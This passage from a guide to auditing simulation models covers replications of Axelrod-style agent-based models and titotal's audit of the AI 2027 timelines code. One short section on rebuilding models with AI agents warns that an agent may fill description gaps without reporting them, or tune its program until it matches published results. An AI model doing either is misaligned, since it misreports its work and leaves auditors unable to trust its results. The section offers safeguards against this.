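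For each gap, the auditor records the passage, the possible readings, the one chosen and the reason, preferably before comparing the output with the published results. Sometimes another part of the article settles the question. In *A Replication That Failed*, Will and Hegselmann (2008) had to decide whether dishonest agents (the simulated people) in a model of trust could fake the signs of honesty. The article was ambiguous, but its conclusion suggested letting agents learn to fake these signs in future research, so Will and Hegselmann inferred that agents could not yet do so. The original modelers later confirmed this. If nothing in the text settles the question, the auditor can program every plausible reading and see which ones change the result.

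The auditor's own program needs checking too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod once spent several weeks finding out whether a strange result from one of his models was a bug. In *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, Axelrod (2003) writes that confirming that a program is correct often takes substantially more work than writing it. One safeguard is for two people to rebuild the model separately and compare their programs before either looks at the original's results.

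### Three grades of agreement

In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues worked out what it means for two models to agree. Their test case was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. It places villages on a square grid and gives each one several cultural features, such as dress or language. At each step the program picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. The more features the two share, the more likely the village is to copy another feature from the neighbour. Villages with nothing in common never influence each other, so the process stops when all neighbours are either identical or completely different. The program then counts the regions of identical villages.

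Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein tried to reproduce Axelrod's results in Sugarscape, their own much larger simulation. They adapted an existing program but took the rules from a draft of Axelrod's article, because the team had chosen not to use his code. The comparison led the team to distinguish three grades of agreement.

Numerical identity means that both programs give exactly the same numbers. In five of the nine settings tested on a 10 by 10 grid, every run of both programs ended with a single region. Models with random elements rarely agree so exactly. An auditor can still ask for numerical identity where nothing is random, for example in a run with every parameter fixed.

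Distributional equivalence means that the two sets of results are statistically indistinguishable. With five features and 15 possible values for each, Axelrod's ten runs averaged 20.0 regions, with a standard deviation of 10.1. Sugarscape's ten runs averaged 21.3, with a standard deviation of 12.6.

Two models are relationally equivalent if they show the same relations between variables, even if their numbers differ. Axelrod's most surprising finding was that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid gets bigger. On a 20 by 20 grid, his program averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape averaged 9.23, a difference too large to attribute to chance with 40 runs of each program. But both averages were below the roughly 20 regions that each program produced on the 10 by 10 grid, so Sugarscape reproduced the fall.

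The team traced the mismatch to the order in which villages act. In Sugarscape, every village had one turn before any had a second, whereas Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time, so some acted twice before others had acted at all. The team had noticed this difference at the start and judged it too small to matter. When Axtell changed the order, Sugarscape's average on the large grid rose to 14.8 and the test no longer showed a difference. The exercise, including some extra experiments, took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours. It also required a meeting to clear up ambiguities in the draft, although Axelrod's model is simple enough to describe in a few paragraphs.

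The other eleven comparisons all passed, but some of them were weak tests. In one, Axelrod's runs averaged 3.2 regions and Sugarscape's 5.3, and with ten runs each the test could not rule out chance. In the setting where the averages were 20.0 and 21.3, a rough calculation suggests that the programs would have had to differ by about ten regions, half the average, for the test to detect a difference. Axtell and colleagues recognised that a modeller who wants to pass can simply do fewer runs. They suggested instead requiring the modeller to show that the difference is smaller than some stated limit.

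An auditor can do this by calculating a confidence interval for the difference between the averages and accepting the rebuild only if the whole interval is within the limit. For a limit of two regions in that setting, each side would need at least 250 runs, even if the two averages were equal. If the published average comes from only ten runs, its random error alone is about six regions either way.

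The grade of equivalence an auditor should ask for depends on what people use the model to claim. A claim that automation has a 20% chance of happening within two years requires distributional equivalence, since two programs can share a median and still differ widely at the extremes. Relational equivalence may be enough for the claim that slower growth in computation delays automation.

### A missing rule for ties

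In 2001 Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Axelrod published a model in which cooperation doesn't depend on help being returned. Each of 100 agents has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. In every generation each agent meets a few others chosen at random. If its tag differs from another's by no more than its tolerance, it lowers its own score slightly to raise the other's by more. The program then compares each agent with another chosen at random, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod concluded that agents can establish cooperation by helping others with sufficiently similar tags.

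In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt the model twice, independently. With three or more meetings per generation, both rebuilds came within half a percentage point of the published donation rates. With two meetings, agents donated in 4.3% of encounters in the original but 42.6% in both rebuilds. Two separate programs were unlikely to contain the same mistake, so the most likely source of the difference was the description. It did not cover what happens when two agents have the same score, so Edmonds and Hales tried three rules for such ties.

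| Version | Donation rate, 2 meetings | Donation rate, 3 meetings | Donation rate, 3 meetings, higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 4.3% | 73.6% | 24.7% |
| Tie decided at random | 42.6% | 73.7% | 45.9% |
| Current agent wins a tie | 4.4% | 73.7% | 26.2% |
| Randomly chosen opponent wins a tie | 49.6% | 73.7% | 46.7% |

The original program very probably let the current agent win. This rule reproduces the published rates closely across all the settings, including the few where the choice makes a large difference. Edmonds and Hales found the rule by looking for a match, so matching only one number would have been weak evidence. The middle column also shows how easily a rebuild can pass, since an auditor who tried only three meetings would have reported near-perfect agreement.

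Edmonds and Hales then used the rebuilt programs to test the explanation as well as the numbers. When they allowed donation only if the difference in tags was strictly less than the tolerance, instead of less than or equal to it, donation disappeared in every setting. When they added a tiny random change to each tag as it passed to an offspring, the donation rate at three meetings fell from about 74% to between 1.5% and 5.1%, depending on the tie rule. Nearly all the donations had been between agents with identical tags, which the rules require to donate to each other. They therefore narrowed the conclusion to say that compulsory donation between agents with identical tags can establish cooperation where groups of such agents can copy themselves exactly.

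Roberts and Sherratt objected in *Does similarity breed cooperation?* that the model forces agents with identical tags to cooperate. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002) conceded the point in a reply with the same title. This exchange predates the rebuild, so it does not cover the tie rule.

### A norm that lasted a hundred generations

A rebuild can also match the published results and still overturn the conclusion. In 1986 Axelrod published a model of how a group enforces a norm against cheating. Each of 20 agents gets repeated chances to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Any agent that sees the cheating can punish it, which takes 9 points from the cheater and 2 from the punisher. In an extended version, agents can also punish those who saw cheating and didn't punish it. Agents with higher scores leave more offspring. Axelrod ran the extended version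 five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm became established every time.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran their rebuild 1,000 times. After 100 generations the norm against cheating was almost always established, as Axelrod had found, but after a million generations it had usually collapsed. When agents hardly ever cheat, they do so only when the chance of being seen is very low, so an agent that fails to punish is also unlikely to be caught. Agents then become less willing to punish, until cheating is worthwhile again. Cutting both the penalty for not punishing and the payoff lost by imposing it to a tenth made the norm collapse quickly, while raising the gain from cheating from 3 to 10 made it last in almost all runs.

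Galan and Izquierdo do not fault Axelrod for this, since he lacked the computing power for such long runs in 1986. They also list the gaps they had to fill, one of which affects their own finding. Under Axelrod's rule, agents at least one standard deviation above the average score leave two offspring, and those at least one standard deviation below it leave none. If every agent has the same score, the standard deviation is zero and every agent meets both conditions. Galan and Izquierdo then gave every agent two offspring and removed half of the offspring at random. They warn that a different choice can change the long-run results significantly.

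Equal scores are common when the norm is established, because nobody is cheating. The long-run collapse therefore depends partly on a reading of Axelrod's description that nobody can check against his five short runs. The results also varied substantially across three other ways of selecting parents, and the norm collapsed quickly under one of them. This is good evidence that Axelrod's conclusion is fragile, but weaker evidence of what his own program would have done if he had run it for longer.

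### An assumption missing from the article

Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato published a model in 2002 to explain why Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do. The model's simulated people live in neighbourhoods and learn from experience whether to cheat, whom to trust and whether to trade with outsiders. Macy and Sato varied how often they moved. Moderate mobility increased trust in strangers, but trust broke down when mobility was very high. Macy and Sato presented this breakdown as a warning for the United States.

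Will and Hegselmann rebuilt the model from the article and reproduced the increase in trust but not the breakdown. Macy and Sato (2008) accepted in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann* that some of their description was unclear. For example, they had written "strangers" instead of "newcomers" and had not mentioned that their program rounded down the number of neighbourhoods. They rejected most of the other criticisms and argued that a steady increase in trust supported their explanation better than their original results did. This may be true, but Will and Hegselmann (2008) pointed out in *Remark on a Reply* that it does not explain why the breakdown failed to appear.

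Will and Hegselmann also wrote that they had sent several emails asking for the code. Macy and Sato searched their records and found two emails with questions about the model but no request for code, and Macy regretted not having offered it. An auditor can avoid this kind of dispute by asking for the code explicitly and keeping the correspondence.

Macy and Sato then supplied the code, and Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, found an assumption in it that their article never mentions. People who had just moved did not update their willingness to trade with outsiders until they had spent a full round in the new neighbourhood. A new rebuild with this delay gave results close to the published ones, but without it, mobility had no effect on trust in strangers. Will thought the delay was most probably unintended. In the paper's notes, he adds that the version without the delay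 also differed from his first rebuild with Hegselmann, mainly because the two versions handled learning differently.

In a second reply, in 2010, Macy and Sato called the delay unnecessary and said that they would now use Will's version. They also halved the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes behaviour. Trust then nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2 and declined above that. Because they lowered the learning rate after Will had shown that the effect vanished at the old one, the new runs show that mobility can have this effect, not that it usually does. This supports the modest claim in their first reply, that the model shows how mobility could explain the difference between the two countries, but it doesn't justify a warning to one of them. The point where trust starts to decline had moved from 0.9 to 0.2 after two changes to the program.

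Rerunning Macy and Sato's code would have reproduced their published results, including the delay. Rebuilding the model showed that something was missing from the article, but Will needed the code to find out what.

### Standard forms of description

Modellers have developed standard forms to prevent such omissions. The best known for agent-based models is ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details), which ecologists introduced in 2006. An ODD description covers, in a fixed order, the model's purpose, the things it represents and their properties, the sequence of events, the general ideas behind the design, the starting state, any outside data, and the full rules for each process. In TRACE, which also comes from ecology, modellers record how they developed a model, including the problem they set out to solve, the quality of their data, the reasons for their main design choices, and the tests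 they ran on the code and its output. An auditor can use an ODD description to rebuild a model and a TRACE record to find out what its makers have already tried.

The failures above suggest that these forms would prevent some problems but not others. ODD asks modellers for the full rules of each process, which in the tag model would have included what happens in a tie. It would not have prevented the mismatch between Sugarscape and Axelrod's program, because the team already knew that the two chose the next village differently. Modellers can also describe only what they know is in the program, so Macy and Sato could have filled in every heading and still left out the delay, if it really was an accident. ODD descriptions are also mostly prose, which can be as ambiguous as the prose in any other article. This assessment is based on past failures, and a direct test would be to give programmers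 the same model with and without an ODD description and compare their rebuilds.

Axtell and colleagues recommend that modellers publish the distribution of their results as well as the averages. They could compare their models properly only because Axelrod still had the results of all 210 runs. An auditor who rebuilds a model can also publish the new version, which spares others the work. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes the first systematic reproduction of a contest between strategies for a repeated game of cooperation. The strategies are now part of a shared software library, and some lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents and in games where moves sometimes go wrong.

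### Rebuilding with AI agents

A language-model agent (an AI system that can write and run programs by itself) could make rebuilding much less work. The main risk is that it will fill a gap in the description with something plausible without reporting it. An agent working from the 2001 article on tags would have to choose how to handle ties, and all three rules in the table run without an error. If the agent also has access to the published results, it may keep adjusting its program until the numbers match, and the auditor will not know whether it recovered the original rule or found another that also fits. The original code, or somebody else's rebuild, may also have been in the language model's training data, in which case a match would be weak evidence that the description is complete.

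An auditor can reduce these risks by giving the agent the description without the results, requiring a list of every choice the description leaves open, and comparing the output with the published results only after the code is final. The auditor can also have several agents rebuild the model separately. Where their programs differ, the description is probably ambiguous. Agreement is less informative because copies of one language model may all make the same guess. A different language model or a human programmer is therefore a better check than another copy.

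### When there is only prose and charts

Some scenarios come with no equations, so an auditor can't rebuild the model but can still test whether the scenario's statements are consistent. Suppose a scenario has a company running 200,000 copies of an AI system in March and 300,000 in September, and elsewhere describes the number as doubling every six months. Growth of 50% in six months implies a doubling time of 6 × ln 2 / ln 1.5, or 10.3 months, so one of the statements is wrong. If AI makes research three times as fast, six months of work should produce 18 months of ordinary progress, and the auditor can check whether later events fit.

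The auditor can also look for an unstated formula in a chart by reading points off the curve and plotting them on a logarithmic scale. A constant doubling time gives a straight line, and a shrinking doubling time gives a line that bends upwards. If each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, the model may use that as a rule. Other formulas may fit the same points equally well, though, especially if the chart has only a few.

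An auditor cannot recover a model's input distributions from its published results. A median wait of 30 months for five doublings is consistent with a doubling time anywhere from 4 to 8 months, which gives a 20% chance of a wait under two years, but also with a range from 2 to 10 months, which gives a 35% chance. A chart of the full spread of waits would distinguish these two cases, but it would not show where the spread comes from. Waits of 20 to 40 months could result from five doublings of uncertain length, or from doublings of exactly six months if today's horizon is so uncertain that between 3.3 and 6.7 of them are needed. Better measurements of current AI systems would narrow the forecast only in the second case, so an auditor who wants to know what evidence would improve the forecast has to ask the authors for their inputs.

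## Checking that the code matches the description: the AI 2027 audit

An auditor can verify a model by comparing its description with its code. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal did this for the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The program had only about 300 lines, and titotal audited it in spare time. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the work high quality and praised titotal for sharing the code behind the graphs and giving the forecasters a chance to criticise the audit.

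The forecasters had offered to pay for criticism, and they gave $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, another critic who had found some of the same problems. They corrected several mistakes but rejected most of titotal's criticisms in a long reply in December 2025.

### What the program was supposed to do

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will develop a superhuman coder. It uses two methods, and most of the audit concerns the simpler one, which extends METR's time horizon trend. This method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland's central estimate was 10 years of human work and Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half, both with wide ranges.

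The program draws a doubling time at random, with a median of 4.5 months, and calculates how long the horizon takes to reach the threshold. It adds some months for making the system fast and cheap enough, then shortens the total to account for AI systems speeding up AI research. The forecasters also allowed the doubling time to change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling takes equally long, a 45% chance that each is quicker than the one before, and a 10% chance that each is slower. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. When doublings get quicker, growth is superexponential, meaning faster than exponential.

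The model changed while titotal was auditing it. Lifland dated his update 7 May, but it didn't appear on the public website until around 8 June, and it wasn't announced. By then titotal had written most of the audit, which links to an archived copy of the write-up and discusses the new version only briefly. The code also seemed to start each simulation from the computer's current date. If so, running the same program a month later could produce a different forecast.

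### Turning a sentence into an equation

The write-up contained almost no equations. For the superexponential case, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that "each successive doubling takes 10% less time", which titotal turned into a formula to find out what it implies.

Let T0 be the time the first doubling takes, and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T0, then T0(1 − α), then T0(1 − α)², and so on. The first n of them add up to

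t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α.

The code uses this sum. To get the horizon at a given time, we solve for the number of doublings,

n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α),

and double the starting horizon H0 that many times:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

The formula correctly returns H0 at t = 0 and 2H0 at t = T0. The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α is 0.1, so the horizon grows without limit as t approaches T0/α and the bracketed term shrinks to zero. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, this happens at 45 months, around the start of 2029. For later dates the bracketed term is negative and the formula returns a complex number, as titotal found when computing the horizon for 2030.

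If each doubling takes "10% less time" than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, which a reader could easily miss because 10% sounds like a mild adjustment. As titotal acknowledged, this does not by itself make the curve wrong, because the program stops once the horizon reaches the threshold. But the curve has a large effect well before the limit. The write-up counts two working years as 4,000 hours. At that rate, Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 working hours and Lifland's is 20,000. The table leaves out all the model's other adjustments.

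| Assumption | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 | 37 |
| The same, but starting from 15 nanoseconds | 44.6 | 44.8 |

The forecasters' estimates of the threshold differ by a factor of 80, one of their largest disagreements. This shifts the forecast by 28 months under exponential growth, but by less than eight months under the superexponential curve.

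The limit depends on α as much as on T0. Halving the reduction to 5% would raise the limit from 45 months to 90. But the original program varied only T0 and used 10% for α in every superexponential run. Titotal thought this strange for one of the most influential numbers in the model, and the forecasters did not explain the choice of 10% in their write-up. The settings Johnson posted for one of his tests include a range for the superexponential speed-up, which is marked as unused and was probably left over from an earlier design. Lifland's May version did draw α at random. Titotal also objected that the program treated the starting horizon as exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate has wide error bars. The forecasters replied that this uncertainty would make little difference, and judging by the table, they seem to be right about the superexponential runs.

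### Trying absurd inputs

Extreme inputs make an easy test because the auditor often knows roughly what the answer should be. If the best AI systems could only do tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds, nobody would expect a superhuman coder within a few years. Johnson ran the program with a range of starting horizons, including this one, and found that the median arrival date moved only from 2027 to 2035. Even with the lowest starting horizon, the program gave about a 10% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive within a year.

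This is because the limit, T0/α, depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. Under the superexponential rule, reaching the threshold from 15 nanoseconds still takes less than 45 months in total, as the last row of the table shows.

Johnson argued that the superexponential runs therefore determine the early part of the forecast almost regardless of what current AI can do. If nearly all of them finish before the exponential runs, they supply the first 45% of Lifland's distribution, and the overall median falls when only about one in nine of the exponential runs has finished. A reader would assume that the median mainly reflects how far AI has to go. Johnson thought that the forecasters should have put such a dominant assumption at the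 front of the write-up instead of in a table, and published tests of this kind themselves.

Lifland first replied that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different results. After more discussion, he agreed that the program probably behaved wrongly when the horizon started very low, because it tied the speedup in doublings to the simulation's date instead of AI's capability level. The December reply explains how to correct this. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should start with a longer doubling time. Under the 10% rule, an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would then take more than 16 years to complete its first doubling and about 160 years just to reach 15 minutes.

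This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but not of the program, which let users change the starting horizon without changing the doubling time. The mistake would also affect ordinary updates. Someone who raises the starting horizon to 30 minutes after a better model comes out should also shorten the next doubling by 10%, but the write-up didn't mention this.

Titotal also checked the upper end of the curve. With the median parameters, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 years of human work in about five weeks. Titotal asked what could cause such a jump, since computing power, data and staff would barely change in that time and the model accounts separately for AI speeding up research. Most runs stop long before this point, but about one in ten of Lifland's runs uses a threshold above 1,200 years, the top of his 80% range.

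Johnson also objected that the program let research speed up enormously without checking whether there would be enough chips for the experiments. And he thought the forecasters had counted some evidence twice. They cited the recent acceleration in METR's data as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but the program already included AI speeding up research, which could explain the same acceleration. Lifland answered that these are separate processes and that a model should include both. He may be right, but if both processes contributed to the acceleration, the recent data cannot be full evidence for each. After a later call, he and Johnson still disagreed on some points, but Lifland had several changes to make.

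### Running the model backwards

The most consequential mistake was in the part of the program that handles the research speed-up. It uses a progress multiplier, which is the speed of algorithmic research with AI's help divided by its speed without it. In the forecasters' worked example, the multiplier is 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The program has to fill in the values in between. If x is the share of the remaining progress that AI developers have made, the code used

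m(x) = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x,

which gives 3.06 at the halfway point.

The formula doesn't treat 2025 differently from any other year, so titotal ran it backwards by making x negative. The multiplier soon dropped below 1, which would mean that earlier AI tools had slowed researchers down. By titotal's calculation, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated in the same write-up that AI tools had made algorithmic research 3% to 30% faster. The forecasters had apparently assumed that setting today's multiplier to 1.1 would keep the model consistent with this estimate, but the formula also determines every past value.

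Titotal concluded that the formula was unjustified. The forecasters looked into it and found a programming error. They had meant to interpolate the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, and then add the 1 back:

m(x) = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x.

This version gives 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1, however far back it runs.

A rough calculation shows how much the error matters. The program treats half of AI progress as coming from algorithms, which speed up by the multiplier m, and half from computation, which does not speed up, so the overall pace is (1 + m)/2 times the 2024 pace. Suppose a superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 pace, roughly the median in this method. It would then arrive in about 31 months with the faulty formula and about 39 with the intended one. When the forecasters corrected the formula in the full simulation, the median moved by 9 months.

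The description was too vague for a comparison with the code to settle what the formula should be. The forecasters admit that neither of their write-ups was precise enough to demonstrate what Lifland intended. Their best evidence of his intention is that the code stored each multiplier with the 1 already subtracted, an odd choice if he wanted to interpolate the whole multiplier. Titotal found the problem by comparing what the model implied about the past with what the forecasters themselves believed about it.

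The forecasters reported a related mistake of their own. Their multiplier of 1.1 compared the pace of research in 2025 with the pace without AI, but the program measured progress in months at the 2024 pace, which already included some help from AI. They estimated that the multiplier was about 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024, so the gain since then was smaller than the program assumed.

Titotal also extended the time horizon curves into the past. With Jurkovic's central parameters, the superexponential curve missed METR's measurements badly, and the exponential curve came closer but still did not match them well. Titotal pointed out that the "exponential" curve was itself superexponential once the program added the research speed-up, and the forecasters have since clarified the label.

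After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better, but the exponential curve fitted the earliest systems worse. The error had slowed past progress in the model, which hid that 4.5 months is shorter than the historical doubling time. The forecasters say the superexponential fit is largely luck, since they never ran the model backwards before publishing it. They say they would have found the error if they had.

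They also ran the corrected multiplier backwards and compared it with estimates for past AI systems that they had collected from six people before seeing the result. The two roughly agreed. This is a fairly weak test, because three of the six were Lifland, Jurkovic and Daniel Kokotajlo, and the others were scholars working with the AI Futures Project. The agreement shows only that the corrected program is consistent with what its makers believe.

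A poor backcast is a reason to look for an error, but it does not prove that there is one. METR's series had 11 data points at the time, and the forecasters note that it joins three sets of tasks with different properties. Titotal also set every parameter to its central value instead of drawing the values at random. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that such a run can give a date significantly different from the median of many random runs. The forecasters checked this case and found little difference in the date of the superhuman coder.

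### Tracing an input to the output

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR has tested people and AI systems. The forecasters estimate when AI will reach a score of 1.5, which they take to be about the level of the best human. The program then extends the time horizon to tasks that take about a month, and adds time for other obstacles, such as large codebases and vague instructions.

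To estimate the date of the first step, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the best RE-Bench scores and showed it in a chart. The curve reaches a score of 1.5 sometime in 2026. Titotal searched the code for the variable that holds this date and found that each forecaster had typed in a range. The program never read the scores or the fitted curve, so changing the scores would not have changed the forecast.

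The fitted curve gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027, but Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026. According to the write-up, the fit probably overestimated the rate of progress, because METR had reported no new top scores in the first quarter of 2025. This could explain why Lifland's dates are mostly later than the fit's, but not why Jurkovic's are earlier.

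At first titotal also wrote that the forecasters had left this input out of both their summary table and the rest of the write-up, and called this the write-up's clearest falsehood. Titotal was right about the code but should have searched the whole write-up before calling it false, because the input was in another table, in the section on RE-Bench. Titotal corrected the audit and apologised for the word "falsehood", but maintained that readers would still think the fitted curve fed the simulation. The forecasters agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence saying that the fit informed their dates but was not their only source. They also pointed out that two forecasters could not have entered different dates if both had used the output of the same curve.

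The write-up's claim that changing the highest possible score "doesn't change the forecast much" had a similar problem. The forecasters had modelled this ceiling as about 2.0 and tried only values well above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the fitted curve would never reach the target. They have since added the words "within this range" to the claim. When titotal used a program to fit the ceiling, the result was close to the scores AI had already achieved. The forecasters reasonably rejected that fit, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0.

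Tracing also revealed inputs that contradicted each other. The second method shortened the doubling time to about 3 months once AI mastered RE-Bench, even in runs where doubling times were supposed to stay constant. The forecasters said they had tried to cover the exponential and superexponential cases with a single number, and agreed that this was not ideal. Their estimate of the extra time for large codebases also assumed a doubling time of 3 months. But in a superexponential run, another eight doublings would have happened by then, cutting the doubling time to about 1.3 months. The forecasters replied that titotal might be right, and they dropped RE-Bench from the next model.

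### Matching a chart to a run

The *AI 2027* website explained the forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027 with a chart showing a curve that ran through past AI systems' time horizons and into the future. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Titotal found no code in the repository that could have produced the curve.

The curve did not match its caption either. titotal read points off the chart and found that the horizon took about 18 months to go from 8 seconds to 16, and about a year to go from 16 to 30. The second step was about a third shorter, far more than 15%. Lifland confirmed that the curve was a rough illustration and did not come from the model. Months later, the forecasters discovered that they had also drawn the illustration incorrectly, applying the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead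 of each doubling of the horizon.

The chart also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, an error the forecasters have corrected. It left out two early systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters told titotal that these systems' horizons were too short to be meaningful. Titotal was unconvinced, because the chart included GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds but not GPT-3 at 2 seconds, and adding the missing points made the curve look worse.

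These details mattered because people used the chart to judge the forecast. When OpenAI released new models, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote that their horizons fell on the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo said more cautiously that the new data seemed consistent with the prediction but that it was far too early to tell. Since the curve did not come from the model, readers could learn very little about the model from a good match.

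The forecasters later compared the curve with simulated runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. The published curve was at the edge of these runs, with higher horizons in 2025 than a typical run. They argue that the chart understated their case, because the new models would have looked more impressive beside an actual simulated run. This seems correct, although they acknowledge that the new data was mainly evidence about how fast horizons double, not about whether the doublings get quicker.

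Lifland said he had meant to use a real run but ran out of time before publication. The website now has a revised chart with model runs alongside the original curve. A modeller can avoid this problem by saving the settings and random seed of the run behind each chart and labelling any chart not made from a run as an illustration.

### What the corrections changed

Correcting the interpolation moved the median of the time-horizon method by 9 months. Addressing the problems that titotal and Johnson found, along with a few small improvements by the forecasters, had a much larger total effect. With Lifland's parameters, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Counted from publication in April 2025, the median wait for a superhuman coder roughly doubled, from 28 months to 55.

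The forecasters consider such shifts normal in a young field and stress that 30% is still a substantial chance. They do not think the mistakes make the model bad. They deny that the write-up misrepresented the code, though they have clarified several passages and added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They also removed one of their arguments for superexponential growth, which was that AI companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. Titotal pointed out that this implies slower growth, because if companies finished the older models long before releasing them, progress between the older and newer models took longer than the release dates suggest.

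According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of the corrections. The faulty formula had exaggerated the research speed-ups that come before AI fully automates coding, and the project's next model assumes smaller ones.

The forecasters still defend the superexponential curve, and now think they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main argument depends on METR's definition of a time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take humans. Under this definition, an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI developers can build such a system with finite computation, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

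To illustrate this, Lifland imagines human coders who work 100 times faster than normal. On a long task they have time for 100 attempts. If each attempt independently has only a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. As long as the coders can recognise a success, they pass the 80% standard however long the task is.

The second argument is that very long tasks mostly require general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. The same skills help with one-year and two-year tasks, so later doublings should be easier. Titotal doubts this, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

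The forecasters' two arguments, if right, show that doublings eventually get quicker, but not that this had begun at 15 minutes or that 10% was the right figure. Titotal found other curves that fit the past equally well and give very different dates. Lifland's intuition is that the speedup becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and he says the forecasters' curve is probably too aggressive at short horizons. About seven of the ten doublings between 15 minutes and Jurkovic's threshold come before the horizon reaches one working week.

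Lifland's May version partly dealt with this by delaying the point at which doublings start to speed up in many of the runs. Titotal found the delay strange, although it fits Lifland's reasoning better than the original curve. For the next model, the forecasters returned to the simpler rule because they could not find a better one that was equally simple. They also reduced the typical value of α from 10% to 8%.

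Their position has some later support. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the superexponential phase is already well under way for software tasks whose results are easy to check. On such tasks, an AI that keeps noticing and correcting its mistakes can work for as long as the task requires. The article also says that AI systems often have poor judgement on many other kinds of task and struggle to recognise their own mistakes. A superhuman coder would have to handle those tasks as well.

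## Checking the data and estimates that go in

The corrected AI 2027 program still starts from a time horizon that METR measured and stops at a threshold that two forecasters chose by judgement. A program can follow its description exactly and still give a wrong answer because an input is wrong. The small model from the first section starts from a horizon of 5 hours and gives a 20% chance of month-long tasks within two years. If the true starting horizon is 10 hours, only four doublings remain and the chance is 50%. If it is 2.5 hours, six doublings remain, which would take 24 months even at the fastest doubling time in the modeller's range, so the chance is zero. An outsider who reran or rebuilt the model would still get 20%, because they would use the same 5-hour starting horizon.

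### Tracing an input

To trace an input, an auditor first finds the number's original source and which version the modeller used. METR has revised its figure for Claude Opus 4.5, as it did for GPT-5. The figure rose from 289 minutes to 320 in METR's January 2026 table, after a change of tasks, then fell to about 293 after METR corrected a calculation error.

The auditor then recomputes the input from its source, checking for errors in units, dates and currency conversions. Comparing totals with published figures is a quick test. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) describes such a comparison for a database of more than 1,500 regions in 77 countries, compiled by the economists Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz. The regional figures, added up by country, gave incomes per person that differed significantly from the World Bank's. The paper attributes this to mixed data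 sources and different methods of currency conversion. A mismatch like this helps the auditor decide where to look for errors, but it doesn't show which figures are wrong.

Next, the auditor drops one data point at a time and recalculates the result. Suppose a modeller has 100 yearly records of regional growth, half from years one degree warmer than usual and half from years one degree cooler. Growth was 3% in every record, so temperature had no effect. Someone then mistakenly enters −90% for one of the warm years. Average growth in warm years falls to 1.14%, which is 1.86 points below the average for cool years. The two groups are two degrees apart, so the model estimates that each degree of warming lowers annual growth by 0.93 points. If that loss recurred every year for 25 years, income would end up about 20% lower. The mistaken record produces the entire effect, which disappears only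 when the auditor drops that record.

Errors often affect every record from the same source, so it is usually better to drop those records together. If a country's figures are all wrong, dropping one of its regions changes little, because the other regions still contain the false pattern.

Last, the auditor records whether each input was measured, estimated from other data or guessed. In the AI 2027 model, the starting horizon of 15 minutes was measured, but the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time was a guess. The guess may be right, but nobody can recompute it. Large models have too many inputs to trace them all (CovidSim had 940), so the auditor should start with those that change the result most.

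### One country's data in a climate model

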